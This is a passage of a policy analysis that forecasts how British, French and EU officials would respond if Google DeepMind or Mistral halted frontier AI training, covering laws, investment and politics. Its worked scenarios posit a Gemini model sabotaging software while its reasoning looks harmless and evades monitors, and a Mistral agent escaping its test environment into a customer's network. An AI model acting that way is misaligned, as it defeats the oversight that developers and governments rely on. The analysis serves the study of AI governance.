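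It is unclear what role DeepMind's safety staff would have in a decision to halt. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that a Responsibility and Safety Council reviews safety assessments across DeepMind's teams, but they do not mention a power to stop a project. A member of the GovAI team complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google has not explained who can block a deployment, or what happens when its internal teams disagree. British officials might therefore have trouble finding out who could tell them whether a halt would last.

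### Staff, computing and agreements in Britain

Google does not appear to publish the number of DeepMind staff in Britain. A union bid in May 2026 covered around 1,000 people tied to the London office, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind's British accounts give no headcount because other Alphabet companies employ the staff, but they record £1.01 billion in staff costs for 2024, as FutureSearch notes. That would average about £1 million each for 1,000 people, so the total probably covers many more, even at AI researchers' salaries. Google's whole British arm had 7,029 employees that year, City AM reported, but it is unclear how many worked for DeepMind.

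There is no public breakdown of DeepMind's computing by country either. Google opened a data centre in Hertfordshire in 2025, but most of its large data centres are abroad, and researchers in London can use them remotely. A British order about a training run might therefore concern machines abroad, beyond the reach of British officials.

The government's main agreement with the company is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for three years from December 2025. Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to its scientific models and to work towards a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum. It also promised AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The other party is legally Google LLC of Mountain View, California, and the agreement is voluntary and not legally binding.

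AISI has tested DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement that added shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and work on monitoring models' written reasoning. If DeepMind halted because this monitoring had failed, AISI's specialists would already know the problem well. Sceptics could object that AISI was checking the work of its own research partner, although AISI has published unflattering results about other companies that have agreements with the government.

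### The vanishing promise to put development on hold

In the first version of its safety framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols to keep the model below the dangerous level. The second version, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) reproduces, still allowed for a hold on development. In September 2025 Google left the sentence about a hold out of its section on responding to such a threshold, and the April 2026 version has no equivalent.

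The current version does have a threshold for the danger most relevant to a loss of control. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then assess the risk periodically. If using the model inside the company is too risky, Google must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, but it does not have to stop training.

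A training halt would therefore go beyond Google's written rules. That could make the decision more convincing, since the company would be giving something up voluntarily. But ministers would have no published standard for judging whether the halt was justified or when it should end.

Google also says it aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it does not name them. It offered the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, so British ministers could not assume they would be the first to hear.

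### Hassabis on pausing

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to a newsletter by Robert Wright quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). That week he also said slower progress "may be a good thing", in an interview with Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. But he was talking about component shortages and less open research, which slow everyone without any company having to slow down first.

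Hassabis has consistently set the condition that others must join. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that cooperation on AI "has to be international", because otherwise nations would compete. He did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. He has argued that the present leaders are few and know one another, but that chips would keep improving during a moratorium, so many more people could build powerful models when it ended.

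Hassabis made his most detailed proposal in July 2026, while he was still chief executive. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

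Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials before publishing the plan, and hoped to have the body operating by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He gave Britain no particular role, although he lives and works in London. That was realistic, since most of the developers that would have to slow down are American. The omission also suggests he would turn to Washington first if he wanted others to join a halt.

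He welcomed Burnham's statement on human control in November. Sharing it online, he wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential as AI development accelerated, according to 凤凰网's *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026). He also said he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance between AI's potential and its risks. The outlet does not report him mentioning a pause.

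None of these statements commits Google DeepMind to stop alone. They make a coordinated halt easier to imagine than a unilateral one. Hassabis could now only recommend either kind of halt to Kavukcuoglu and Pichai.

### The parliamentarians' complaint of 2025

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised their open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had made publicly available that March without publishing the results of its safety tests. A short report followed about three weeks later. The signatories, who included Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne, thought this set a dangerous precedent and asked the company to clarify its commitments.

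Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. It had earlier described the March release as experimental. But the public was already using the model, so the parliamentarians had the better argument about timing. Google's reply was more relevant to whether the tests took place, which was not the parliamentarians' main complaint.

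If Google DeepMind called a halt, the same parliamentarians would probably welcome the decision and immediately demand the evidence. The company waited weeks to publish its tests of a model it was selling, and it could expect little patience if it also waited weeks to publish a test alarming enough to stop its work.

### The growth programme and its American companies

The government began its AI growth programme in January 2025, when it accepted the 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Under the plan, it promised to create growth zones with quicker access to electricity and planning permission, increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and use AI more widely in public services. DSIT presents its memorandum with Google DeepMind as a way of delivering the plan.

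American companies supply much of the money and technology. The British and American governments signed an agreement on science and technology in September 2025, and in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* they said they hoped to start "the next Golden Age of Innovation". The UK government says the agreement helped to secure over £24.25 billion in private commitments to British technology in November 2025 alone. eWeek's *Google DeepMind and UK Team Up for £5B AI Deal* (2025) reports that Google committed £5 billion. These are promises of investment, and halting one model's training would not cancel a data centre that also serves Google's search and cloud customers.

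Ministers have also avoided depending on one developer. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a memorandum with Britain, also to support the Action Plan, and Anthropic had signed one earlier. If Google DeepMind stopped training, public services could keep using the existing Gemini models or buy a competitor's newer ones. A halt would harm the programme mainly through investors, who might wonder whether Britain was still a good place to build frontier AI.

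### What ministers could do

| Response | How ministers could do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse the halt | Praise the decision and repeat their appeal not to release uncontrollable systems | MPs would ask why other developers may continue |
| Ask AISI to examine the evidence | Use its existing access and research agreements | Google could refuse or choose what to share |
| Seek matching steps abroad | Call Washington and raise the case in the G20 | The Trump administration opposes slowing down |
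| Stay silent | Call the halt a matter for the company | DeepMind is too prominent in Britain for this to last |
| Press privately for resumption | Call Pichai, or offer electricity, computing or faster planning decisions | A leak would contradict Burnham's position on human control |
| Move contracts and favour to rivals | Choose OpenAI or Anthropic for new public projects | Procurement law, and the risk of teaching developers to hide problems |

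Several of these reactions would probably happen together. Ministers could praise the company's caution in Parliament while officials asked Google when it would resume. Public statements would therefore only partly show how the government had received the halt.

The British government seems unlikely to punish Google openly for a halt. Under the memorandum, taking part neither helps nor harms Google in competition for contracts, and DSIT intends to follow procurement law. The clause does not deal with a halt, but a minister who openly steered contracts away from Google for being cautious would invite a legal challenge. Britain also has no record of treating a developer as the United States treated Anthropic in 2026. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its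 products, as Nolan recounts. That dispute concerned the use of existing models, not a halt, but it shows that a government may take severe measures against a developer whose principles conflict with its aims.

### Whether the law could compel work to continue

No British statute in force appears to let ministers order a company to train an AI model. The closest powers cover other situations:

- Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a takeover or attach conditions to it. They could use this if Alphabet sold DeepMind during a halt, but stopping work is not a sale.
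- The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary emergency regulations, and even confiscate property, if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example. A missing future model would hardly qualify.
- The Cyber Bill would be little help even once Parliament passed it, because ministers would have great difficulty presenting a decision not to build something as a national security risk.

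Employment law is a further obstacle. British courts cannot order an employee to work, so a direction to the company would not force researchers to work on training they believed was dangerous.

Parliament could pass a law to compel DeepMind to continue. The best British precedent for doing this to a foreign-owned company is the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which Parliament passed in one day, on a Saturday in April 2025. It let ministers order British Steel's Chinese owner to keep its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe running. A similar law for AI would be much harder to enforce, because DeepMind's computers are largely outside Britain and its researchers might support the halt, whereas the steelworkers wanted to keep the furnaces going. It would also be much harder to justify, because DeepMind could restart training later, while letting the furnaces go cold might have ruined them.

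Britain's only realistic way to end a halt is to persuade Google to resume. Persuasion is also its only way to prolong one, because the government has no power to make Google wait until AISI is satisfied.

### Why ministers might welcome a halt

Burnham and Narayan have already given the justification for a halt by calling for human control of AI and telling developers not to release systems whose risks they cannot control. They could not easily complain if a London laboratory took that advice. A halt would also give Burnham an example to use when he asks other G20 governments for safety standards in 2027. Most voters tell pollsters they would accept slower AI in return for effective rules, so Burnham and Narayan would take little political risk by praising the halt early.

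A release hold would do Britain especially little harm. Staff would remain at work, the company could keep improving the model, and AISI might test it before anyone else in Europe, as it did with Mythos. Even a training halt would not necessarily empty the London office, because researchers could spend the six months on safety, on scientific models such as AlphaGenome, or on the products Google already sells. The government has promoted DeepMind's scientific work at least as much as its race with OpenAI. The company's *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also describes the partnership as serving both "prosperity and security", which would let ministers support a halt without abandoning the partnership.

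Many of DeepMind's employees might side with the government. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* reports that the London staff who want a union are asking for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Their campaign began over weapons and surveillance, so it does not prove they would support a halt over loss of control. But it suggests some of them care about how Google uses their work as well as how quickly it progresses.

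### Why ministers might resent one

Britain could lose AI researchers if DeepMind halted. The company was already struggling to keep staff in 2026. Competitors were offering very large sums, and several London researchers, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, left for Anthropic. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures partly on frustration at being behind in the race. A halt would put Google further behind, and ambitious researchers might leave rather than wait six months for permission to continue.

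Not all of those departures would harm Britain. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left to found the London company Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to Fortune (2026). Britain would keep the skills and taxes of researchers who left for companies like that. But few start-ups can afford the computing power a frontier laboratory needs, so many researchers who wanted to continue the same work would have to join an American company.

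Investors could also react badly. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 per cent when Hassabis stepped down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Other senior departures became public at the same time, so his decision may not have caused the whole fall. A training halt would probably alarm shareholders more than his departure did. Alphabet's other businesses are large enough to absorb the delay, but ministers would still face headlines about Britain losing the AI race.

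Suspicion about motives could do more damage than either. If Google halted while it was behind its rivals, ministers who remembered the delays to its flagship model in 2026 might suspect it of calling a technical failure a safety decision. An independent finding by AISI would best answer that suspicion, so AISI's access to DeepMind's models would be most valuable when the company most needed people to believe it.

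### A six-month training halt, worked through

Suppose that early in 2027 DeepMind tests an unreleased Gemini model and finds that it can sabotage a software project while its written reasoning looks harmless. The company's monitors miss most of the attempts. Retraining reduces the behaviour but does not remove it, and staff expect it to be harder to detect in a larger model. Kavukcuoglu and Pichai announce that Google will not train a more capable model for six months. The existing Gemini models stay on sale, and the London staff keep their jobs. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers continue to train more capable models.

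No minister has said how the government would respond, so every forecast that follows is an inference, and the percentages are rough judgements.

On the first day, journalists would ask Downing Street whether the prime minister had known about the halt beforehand and whether he agreed with it. The government would probably express cautious support for the company's reasons without calling on others to stop (75 per cent, moderate confidence). Its bland answer about Anthropic's delay suggests it might stay neutral, but Anthropic is American and the delay was short. Burnham has since spoken publicly about the same danger and could not easily say that a halt in London was none of his business. The government is unlikely to criticise the company outright in the first week (5 per cent, high confidence), because ministers would not yet have seen the evidence and would be attacking a company for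 taking a risk seriously.

Within days, ministers would almost certainly ask AISI to examine the test (90 per cent, high confidence). The institute exists for this purpose and already works with DeepMind on monitoring. Google would probably agree, since it would want confirmation, although the White House could interfere, as it did in September 2026. The institute could repeat the sabotage test on the existing model in a few weeks. It would need longer to assess the forecast that a larger model would be worse, and might find that nobody knows whether the forecast is right.

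In the second month, Liam Byrne's committee would probably call Google and AISI to give evidence (80 per cent, high confidence), since it has already questioned both in its inquiry into AI security. The halt would give its members a concrete case for the legal powers they wanted. Burnham would probably mention the halt in his preparations for the Manchester Compact (65 per cent, moderate confidence). He would be very unlikely to obtain a matching halt from another government within the six months (under 5 per cent, high confidence), because President Trump opposes slowing down and British diplomacy moves more slowly than AI companies do.

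The third and fourth months would be harder for ministers. A competitor would very likely have released a better model, and newspapers would compare it with Gemini. If well-known researchers had left London, officials would probably start asking Google privately when it would resume (60 per cent, moderate confidence). They would be less likely to press the company to resume before it had solved the problem if AISI had confirmed the danger (20 per cent, low confidence). The government would be very unlikely to try openly to punish Google by moving contracts (3 per cent, high confidence), though departments might quietly choose a competitor's newer model simply because it was better.

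After six months, Google might want to resume training with better monitoring but no complete solution. Ministers who had praised its caution would then need to know what had changed, and might ask AISI to check the new safeguards first, though Google could refuse. Having initially worried that the halt would last too long, the government could end up worrying that it was too short, and would have no legal power to extend it.

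### Other versions of the halt

| Kind of halt | AISI's finding | Rivals | Likely reception in Britain (inference) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release hold | Confirms the danger | Continue | Welcome, with warnings to businesses and offers of help | High |
| Release hold | Cannot confirm it | Continue | Polite acceptance, with some suspicion of a commercial delay | Moderate |
| Six-month training halt | Confirms the danger | Continue | Public support, then private questions about a restart date | Moderate |
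| Six-month training halt | Cannot confirm it | Continue | Neutral statements and growing private pressure to resume | Moderate |
| Six-month training halt | Confirms the danger | Also halt | Strong endorsement, with Burnham presenting it as a step towards his compact | High |
| Full halt | Confirms the danger | Continue | Sympathy for the reason, but an effort to keep the researchers and their work in Britain | Low |
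| Full halt | Cannot confirm it | Continue | Mostly hostile, with ministers courting other developers | Moderate |

AISI's finding would probably affect the public response more than anything else, because it would let ministers rely on their own specialists instead of a company's word. It would matter less for a full halt, because even a confirmed danger in the next model would not show that DeepMind should stop building more capable models for good, and ministers would ask why it could not continue more carefully. The forecasts for a full halt are the least certain, since no leading developer has tried one and Alphabet would be very unlikely to allow it.

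How long official support lasted would depend partly on whether rivals also stopped. If they did, Britain would lose little ground, and Hassabis's condition for a pause would be nearly met. If they continued, each new release would make the halt look more damaging and less useful, since the danger DeepMind had avoided might appear in someone else's model. Ministers who accepted that argument could conclude either that Google should resume or that Britain should try harder to make the others stop.

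Pressure from the White House could make any of these forecasts wrong. The Pentagon uses Gemini on classified networks, and an American president who wanted Google to keep up with China could press Alphabet directly to end the halt. British ministers would then have to choose between defending a halt that matched their own statements and avoiding a quarrel with the country that supplies most of their AI investment. They would probably stop praising the halt but not condemn it (65 per cent, low confidence), and leave AISI to publish its findings.

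## How France and the EU might receive a halt by Mistral

Mistral has no foreign parent company, so people in Paris could decide on a halt themselves. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, co-founded it, and the French government can call him directly. But Mensch has no plans to slow down, and European governments have put public money into accelerating Mistral's work.

### Owners, customers and data centres

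In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest equity round a European technology company had ever completed. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Samsung Electronics led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity as co-leads. The investment firm EQT manages the Scaleup fund, but *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the European Commission's. Luxembourg also bought shares, and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, added to its holding. Other shareholders include the American chip designer Nvidia and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips and led Mistral's previous round.

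Mistral does not give the size of each stake, so it is unclear how much influence the public investors have. They would still have a financial reason to dislike a training halt, because Mistral raised the money partly to buy computing power for training larger models.

Mistral works with more than 125 large businesses, including Airbus and HSBC. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed services and several public bodies access to Mistral's models, on infrastructure under French control. Mistral has chosen a computing site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and announced another in Sweden. It plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*.

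### How far behind it is

Mistral released its newest model, Large 4, on 6 October. Two days later, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that the company was "a few months" from catching up with the Americans, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He had just raised €3 billion on that prospect, so his estimate needs an independent check.

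The best available check on Mensch's claim is indirect. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight (downloadable) models with the best public closed ones. He calculated that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one about six. If Large 4 is open-weight, like many of Mistral's models, it is at least three months behind on this measure. Mensch's claim could therefore be right, but only if Large 4 is nearly as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

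At least one customer, the German search engine Ecosia, has decided that Mistral is not good enough for the price. It switched to Chinese open-weight models running on European servers and halved its costs, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？欧洲的AI路在何方？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that is otherwise sympathetic to Mistral.

### Lobbying and views on danger

Mistral has opposed strict rules on frontier models since its first year. During the negotiations over the AI Act in 2023, it argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Its best-known advocate was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder. That November, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. They lost, and the Act included a chapter on general-purpose models, although open-weight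 developers won exemptions from some of the lighter duties.

Mistral signed a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard it argue for a European champion. It later joined the call for a two-year delay to the AI Act, but also signed the Code of Practice. By late 2025 it had not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit.

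Mensch is openly sceptical about the American debate on slowing down. In late September 2026 he told CNBC that it had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He spoke a day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Mensch accepts that AI agents with many tools can behave unexpectedly. He proposes containing and monitoring them, and Mistral sells monitoring systems to its business customers. On France Inter he also played down apocalyptic risks.

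Mistral is therefore unlikely to halt while Mensch runs it, and if it did, the cause would more probably be a containment failure than a general fear of superintelligence. A halt would also be unusually persuasive. Politicians can dismiss Amodei's warnings as marketing or habitual worry, but they would find it much harder to dismiss a warning from Mensch, who has spent years saying the danger is exaggerated.

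Many French critics of AI would still be suspicious. *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* (Noyon, 2026) summarises their usual complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from a financial bubble, the loss of skilled work, concentrated wealth, military uses of AI and data centres' carbon emissions. Noyon shares much of this scepticism, but admits that September's warnings made him wonder whether he could rule out the danger.

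### Why governments want a European developer

*Technological sovereignty* means, roughly, the ability to keep using and changing a technology whatever a foreign government or company decides. Mensch argued for it on 15 October in an essay, "Build or surrender". He wrote that European companies already pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions remain available.

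The 18-day cut-off of Anthropic's strongest models in June had given him a good example. In October Elon Musk's SpaceX slowed Ukraine's drones, which depended on its Starlink satellite service, and President Zelensky said this had left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) notes that a European replacement for Starlink is not expected before 2029.

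Huxiu compares Mistral with Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built although the American GPS was free. Galileo was late, cost too much and failed for several days in 2019. But until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and once Europe had its own system, it could refuse terms it disliked. By this argument, Mistral does not have to be the best, because a European second choice that customers could switch to would hold down prices and make threats to cut off supply less effective.

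The comparison is good, except that a navigation satellite is useful for a decade or more, whereas a model can become second-rate within months. Mistral's value as a backup depends on it continuing to train models, so a halt would reduce that value even if every existing product kept working.

### The leaders' discussion in Dublin

EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026), they invited Mensch to speak about Europe's position and Geoffrey Hinton to discuss safety, jobs and society. Hinton is a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. The leaders first considered how Europe could become a "leading and sovereign player", and then turned to safety, security and international governance.

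Von der Leyen said that the EU planned seven gigafactories, up from the original four, and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that she put the investment needed for Europe's wider technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. Macron wanted European AI companies to have computing power, capital and customers inside Europe, and announced a meeting of technology leaders in Paris for 2 December. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI, and said leaders would return to the subject in February 2027.

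The gigafactories are still mainly a plan. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a dispute among governments over competitiveness spending in the EU's 2028–2034 budget had delayed them. *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, 2026), an open letter from 59 entrepreneurs and scientists, warned that whatever this budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". At the end of November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, according to *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, 2026).

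Europe could still reach that target if Mistral halted training, because other companies could use the computers. But the spending would be harder to defend. Finance ministers who already disliked the cost would ask who the computers were for if the EU's best-known developer no longer trained large models.

The Commission is divided over how much a European frontier model matters. In her State of the Union speech in September, von der Leyen argued that Europeans could gain the most from AI without developing the frontier technology themselves, according to a Politico report cited in Guancha's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026). Three months earlier, the Commission had chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open European model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official languages. By its own account, the Commission had also used the New Delhi summit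 to launch the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for "sovereign, large-scale European AI models".

### Little global safety, more dependence

A halt by Mistral would make the world only slightly safer. Somebody else has probably already trained a model at least as capable as the one Mistral would be giving up, American and Chinese laboratories would carry on, and a hacker who wanted open weights could download a Chinese model. A halt by the developer with the most capable model could do more, because it might prevent the most dangerous training run in the world.

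A halt could still prevent a permanent mistake if it came before Mistral published a model's weights, particularly if the model had a dangerous ability that its Chinese equivalents lacked. Experiments can also go wrong at a laboratory that is not in the lead, and an agent that escaped from a test in Paris would do damage even if a more capable one existed in California.

Europe's loss would be easier to see. If Mistral is five months behind the leaders and stops for six, it would restart eleven months behind, assuming the leaders continue at the same pace. By then, customers who need the best model would have gone to an American company, and those who mainly need a cheap model to run on their own servers could follow Ecosia to a Chinese one. Europe would not control the next version of either model.

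Mistral has no obvious replacement. Kostanic (2026), in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, interviews Piotr Sankowski, a signatory of the open letter, who blames national silos for holding Europe back. The Domyn consortium is larger than a national project but has yet to show that it can match Mistral. Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, also describes a more gradual loss of expertise, since young researchers learn to train large models inside a frontier laboratory and some leave to found companies. The same skills are useful for robotics, which is very important to European industry. A halt of a few months would hardly destroy these skills, but a long one might send the people who have them to London or California.

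### What each institution could do

European institutions would differ in their response to a halt because they want different things from Mistral. A halt would benefit some of them and harm others.

| Who | What they want from Mistral | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| French president and ministers | A French champion that is independent of Washington and Beijing | Praise the decision, offer money or computing, press for a restart date | They cannot make researchers train a model |
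| Armed forces ministry | Models it can run without foreign permission | Secure support for existing models, fund work on containment | Its needs are too specialised to pay for a frontier model |
| Commission's industrial side | Users for its computing plans and a return on EU money | Offer gigafactory access, shift support to Domyn or others | The 2028–2034 budget is not settled |
| AI Office | Evidence that frontier developers control their models | Request documents, test models on sale, use the case in talks with other developers | Its authority over a model that exists only in a laboratory is doubtful |
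| European Parliament | No single aim: members disagree on regulation | Hold hearings, seek stricter or looser rules, bargain over the budget | Only the Commission can propose most laws |
| Corporate customers | Good, reliable and affordable models | Stay, add a second supplier or leave | Switching costs, and the sensitive data they wanted to keep in Europe |

France's strongest legal power is over who owns Mistral. If a long halt lowered the company's value, a foreign company might try to buy it for its staff and data centres. A foreign investor needs the economy minister's approval to take control of a French company doing sensitive AI research, and an investor from outside the EU also needs it to pass 25 per cent of the voting rights. The minister can refuse or attach conditions, such as keeping research in France. The state has also been willing to buy strategic technology itself. In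 2025 it agreed to buy the supercomputer business of Atos, whose machines are used to simulate nuclear weapons.

The French government would probably struggle to force Mistral to resume training. France's defence code allows it to requisition goods, services and people when the nation faces a serious threat. In a crisis, ministers could plausibly use that power to keep existing models running for the armed forces. Using it for a model that does not exist yet would greatly stretch the law, and conscripted researchers are unlikely to do their best work.

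The AI Office has more authority to restrict a developer than any British body, but that authority would matter less if Mistral had already halted on its own. Mistral would remain answerable for Large 4 and its older models, so the Office could ask whether they shared the fault. It could not order the company to continue, and its mandate does not cover whether Europe falls behind.

### If Mistral stopped training in February 2027

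Suppose that early in February 2027 an agent built on an unfinished successor to Large 4 escapes its test environment and enters a customer's network. Mistral cuts it off within hours. Its engineers cannot explain how the agent got past their monitors, and they find that a partly trained larger version does the same thing more often. Mensch announces that training will stop until the company can contain the model, and gives no date for resuming. Large 4 and the older models stay on sale, the armed forces keep the models they have, and no one loses a job.

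As in the British case, the forecasts are inferences and the percentages rough judgements.

French ministers would probably begin by offering reassurance that Mistral was behaving responsibly, that services would continue and that France still intended to have its own AI (70 per cent, moderate confidence). Macron is less likely to say in the first week that stopping was the right decision (30 per cent, low confidence), because he would then have to explain why he had urged everyone to go faster. Open criticism from a minister is unlikely (10 per cent, moderate confidence), since attacking a French company after a security incident would help its American competitors.

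In private, the French government would be more insistent than Britain's because it has no second laboratory to turn to. Officials would very probably ask Mensch within the first month for a restart date (85 per cent, moderate confidence). They might also offer public computing time and the state's computer security specialists, who are good, so that Mistral could solve its containment problem sooner (55 per cent, low confidence). Such an offer would appeal to ministers who do not want to choose between safety and sovereignty, because it would serve both, and it would be dangerous only if it came with a deadline.

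The AI Office would almost certainly ask questions (90 per cent, high confidence). An agent would have entered someone else's systems, and the Office pursued OpenAI and Anthropic over similar events in 2026. It would look weak if it treated a European company more gently. The halt might then bring Mistral more official attention than carrying on quietly would have, and other developers would notice.

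It is less clear who would verify Mistral's reasons. INESIA, the French institute for evaluating AI, is a network of existing state bodies and does not have AISI's record of testing frontier models. The AI Office has a few dozen safety staff. If neither could confirm the problem quickly, rumours would spread that Mistral had run out of money or failed to improve its model. These would be plausible because Mistral is behind other developers and a delay would be convenient for it.

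EU leaders were already planning to discuss AI again that month. The halt would dominate the meeting, and both supporters and opponents of strict rules would use it to argue their case (90 per cent, high confidence). Supporters would say that even the industry's leading sceptic had lost control of a model. Opponents would say that Europe needed more money and fewer rules so that its only serious developer could recover. The leaders would be very unlikely to ask American and Chinese developers to stop as well (5 per cent, high confidence). They could more easily agree to fund containment research.

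Most customers would wait, because the existing models would work as well after the announcement as before. Companies that held the weights could keep running them even if Mistral disappeared. The pressure would grow with each new American or Chinese release. After about six months, some large customers would probably have added a second supplier (65 per cent, moderate confidence), and Mistral would have lost business that official approval could not replace.

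The response would differ for other kinds of halt. A release hold would suit France if Mistral first gave the finished model to the French armed forces and security agencies, because they would have a model that others lacked. If Mistral abandoned frontier work for good, the French government would probably try to save the team and its computers under another owner, preferably a French one (75 per cent, low confidence).

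### The case that officials would welcome it

There is a serious argument that this forecast is too gloomy. If Europe can gain the most from AI without building frontier models, as the president of the Commission suggests, it would lose little that it needs if Mistral stopped. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, also wants it to concentrate on productivity. Only 20 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, with national rates ranging from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5.2 per cent in Romania. The billions for the next large model might do more good if they were spent helping businesses, such as small Romanian manufacturers, use existing models.

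Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* takes this furthest. He wants Europe to replace the sprint for the most powerful model with a "marathon" towards the best use of AI. He rejects the argument that someone else will build it anyway, because he thinks no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order it depends on. That is too confident, because a government can switch off a supplier without dominating the world, as Washington had just done for 18 days.

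The political argument is stronger than the economic one. A European company that followed the Commission's advice to get its models under control, at its own expense, would give the EU an example to show the Americans and would answer the charge that Brussels only regulates foreigners. A halt by Mistral would also harm Europe less than a halt by a leading developer would harm the United States. French opinion would probably tolerate it too, since few respondents to CeSIA's poll said they wanted to accelerate.

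Officials who believed all this might sincerely welcome a halt, and some in the AI Office probably would. But they could think that Europe does not need a frontier developer and still not want to lose the one it has. Von der Leyen has continued to promote gigafactories since her speech. Max Junestrand, the head of the Swedish legal AI company Legora, thinks that building a competitive European frontier laboratory is unrealistic, but even he conceded that getting new models later than the Americans was a competitive disadvantage. Officials would therefore be most welcoming of a short halt with a clear reason, and their support would fade if Mistral seemed to be giving up frontier development.

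### The French election of 2027

Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, and France elects his successor in spring 2027. A halt in February would begin under a president who has promoted Mistral by name, but it could last into the term of a successor with no commitment to the company.

During the campaign, every candidate would be asked about the halt. That could harden the government's position, because its own side would not want to face voters as the people who lost French AI. A National Rally president would probably care at least as much about national control, but would be readier to blame EU rules for Mistral's trouble and less willing to let the AI Office examine it. A radical-left president might prefer public ownership, which radical-left deputies have already proposed for the steelmaker ArcelorMittal's French operations. A centrist would probably keep Macron's policy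 but present it differently. These are inferences from the parties' general positions, since none has had to say what it would do about a halt.

After the election, the armed forces would still need models that no foreign government can switch off, and the AI Office would still have its legal powers. But a new president would lack Macron's personal link to Mensch. Macron could call Mensch as an ally, while his successor might have to begin by asking why a company with so much public support had stopped.
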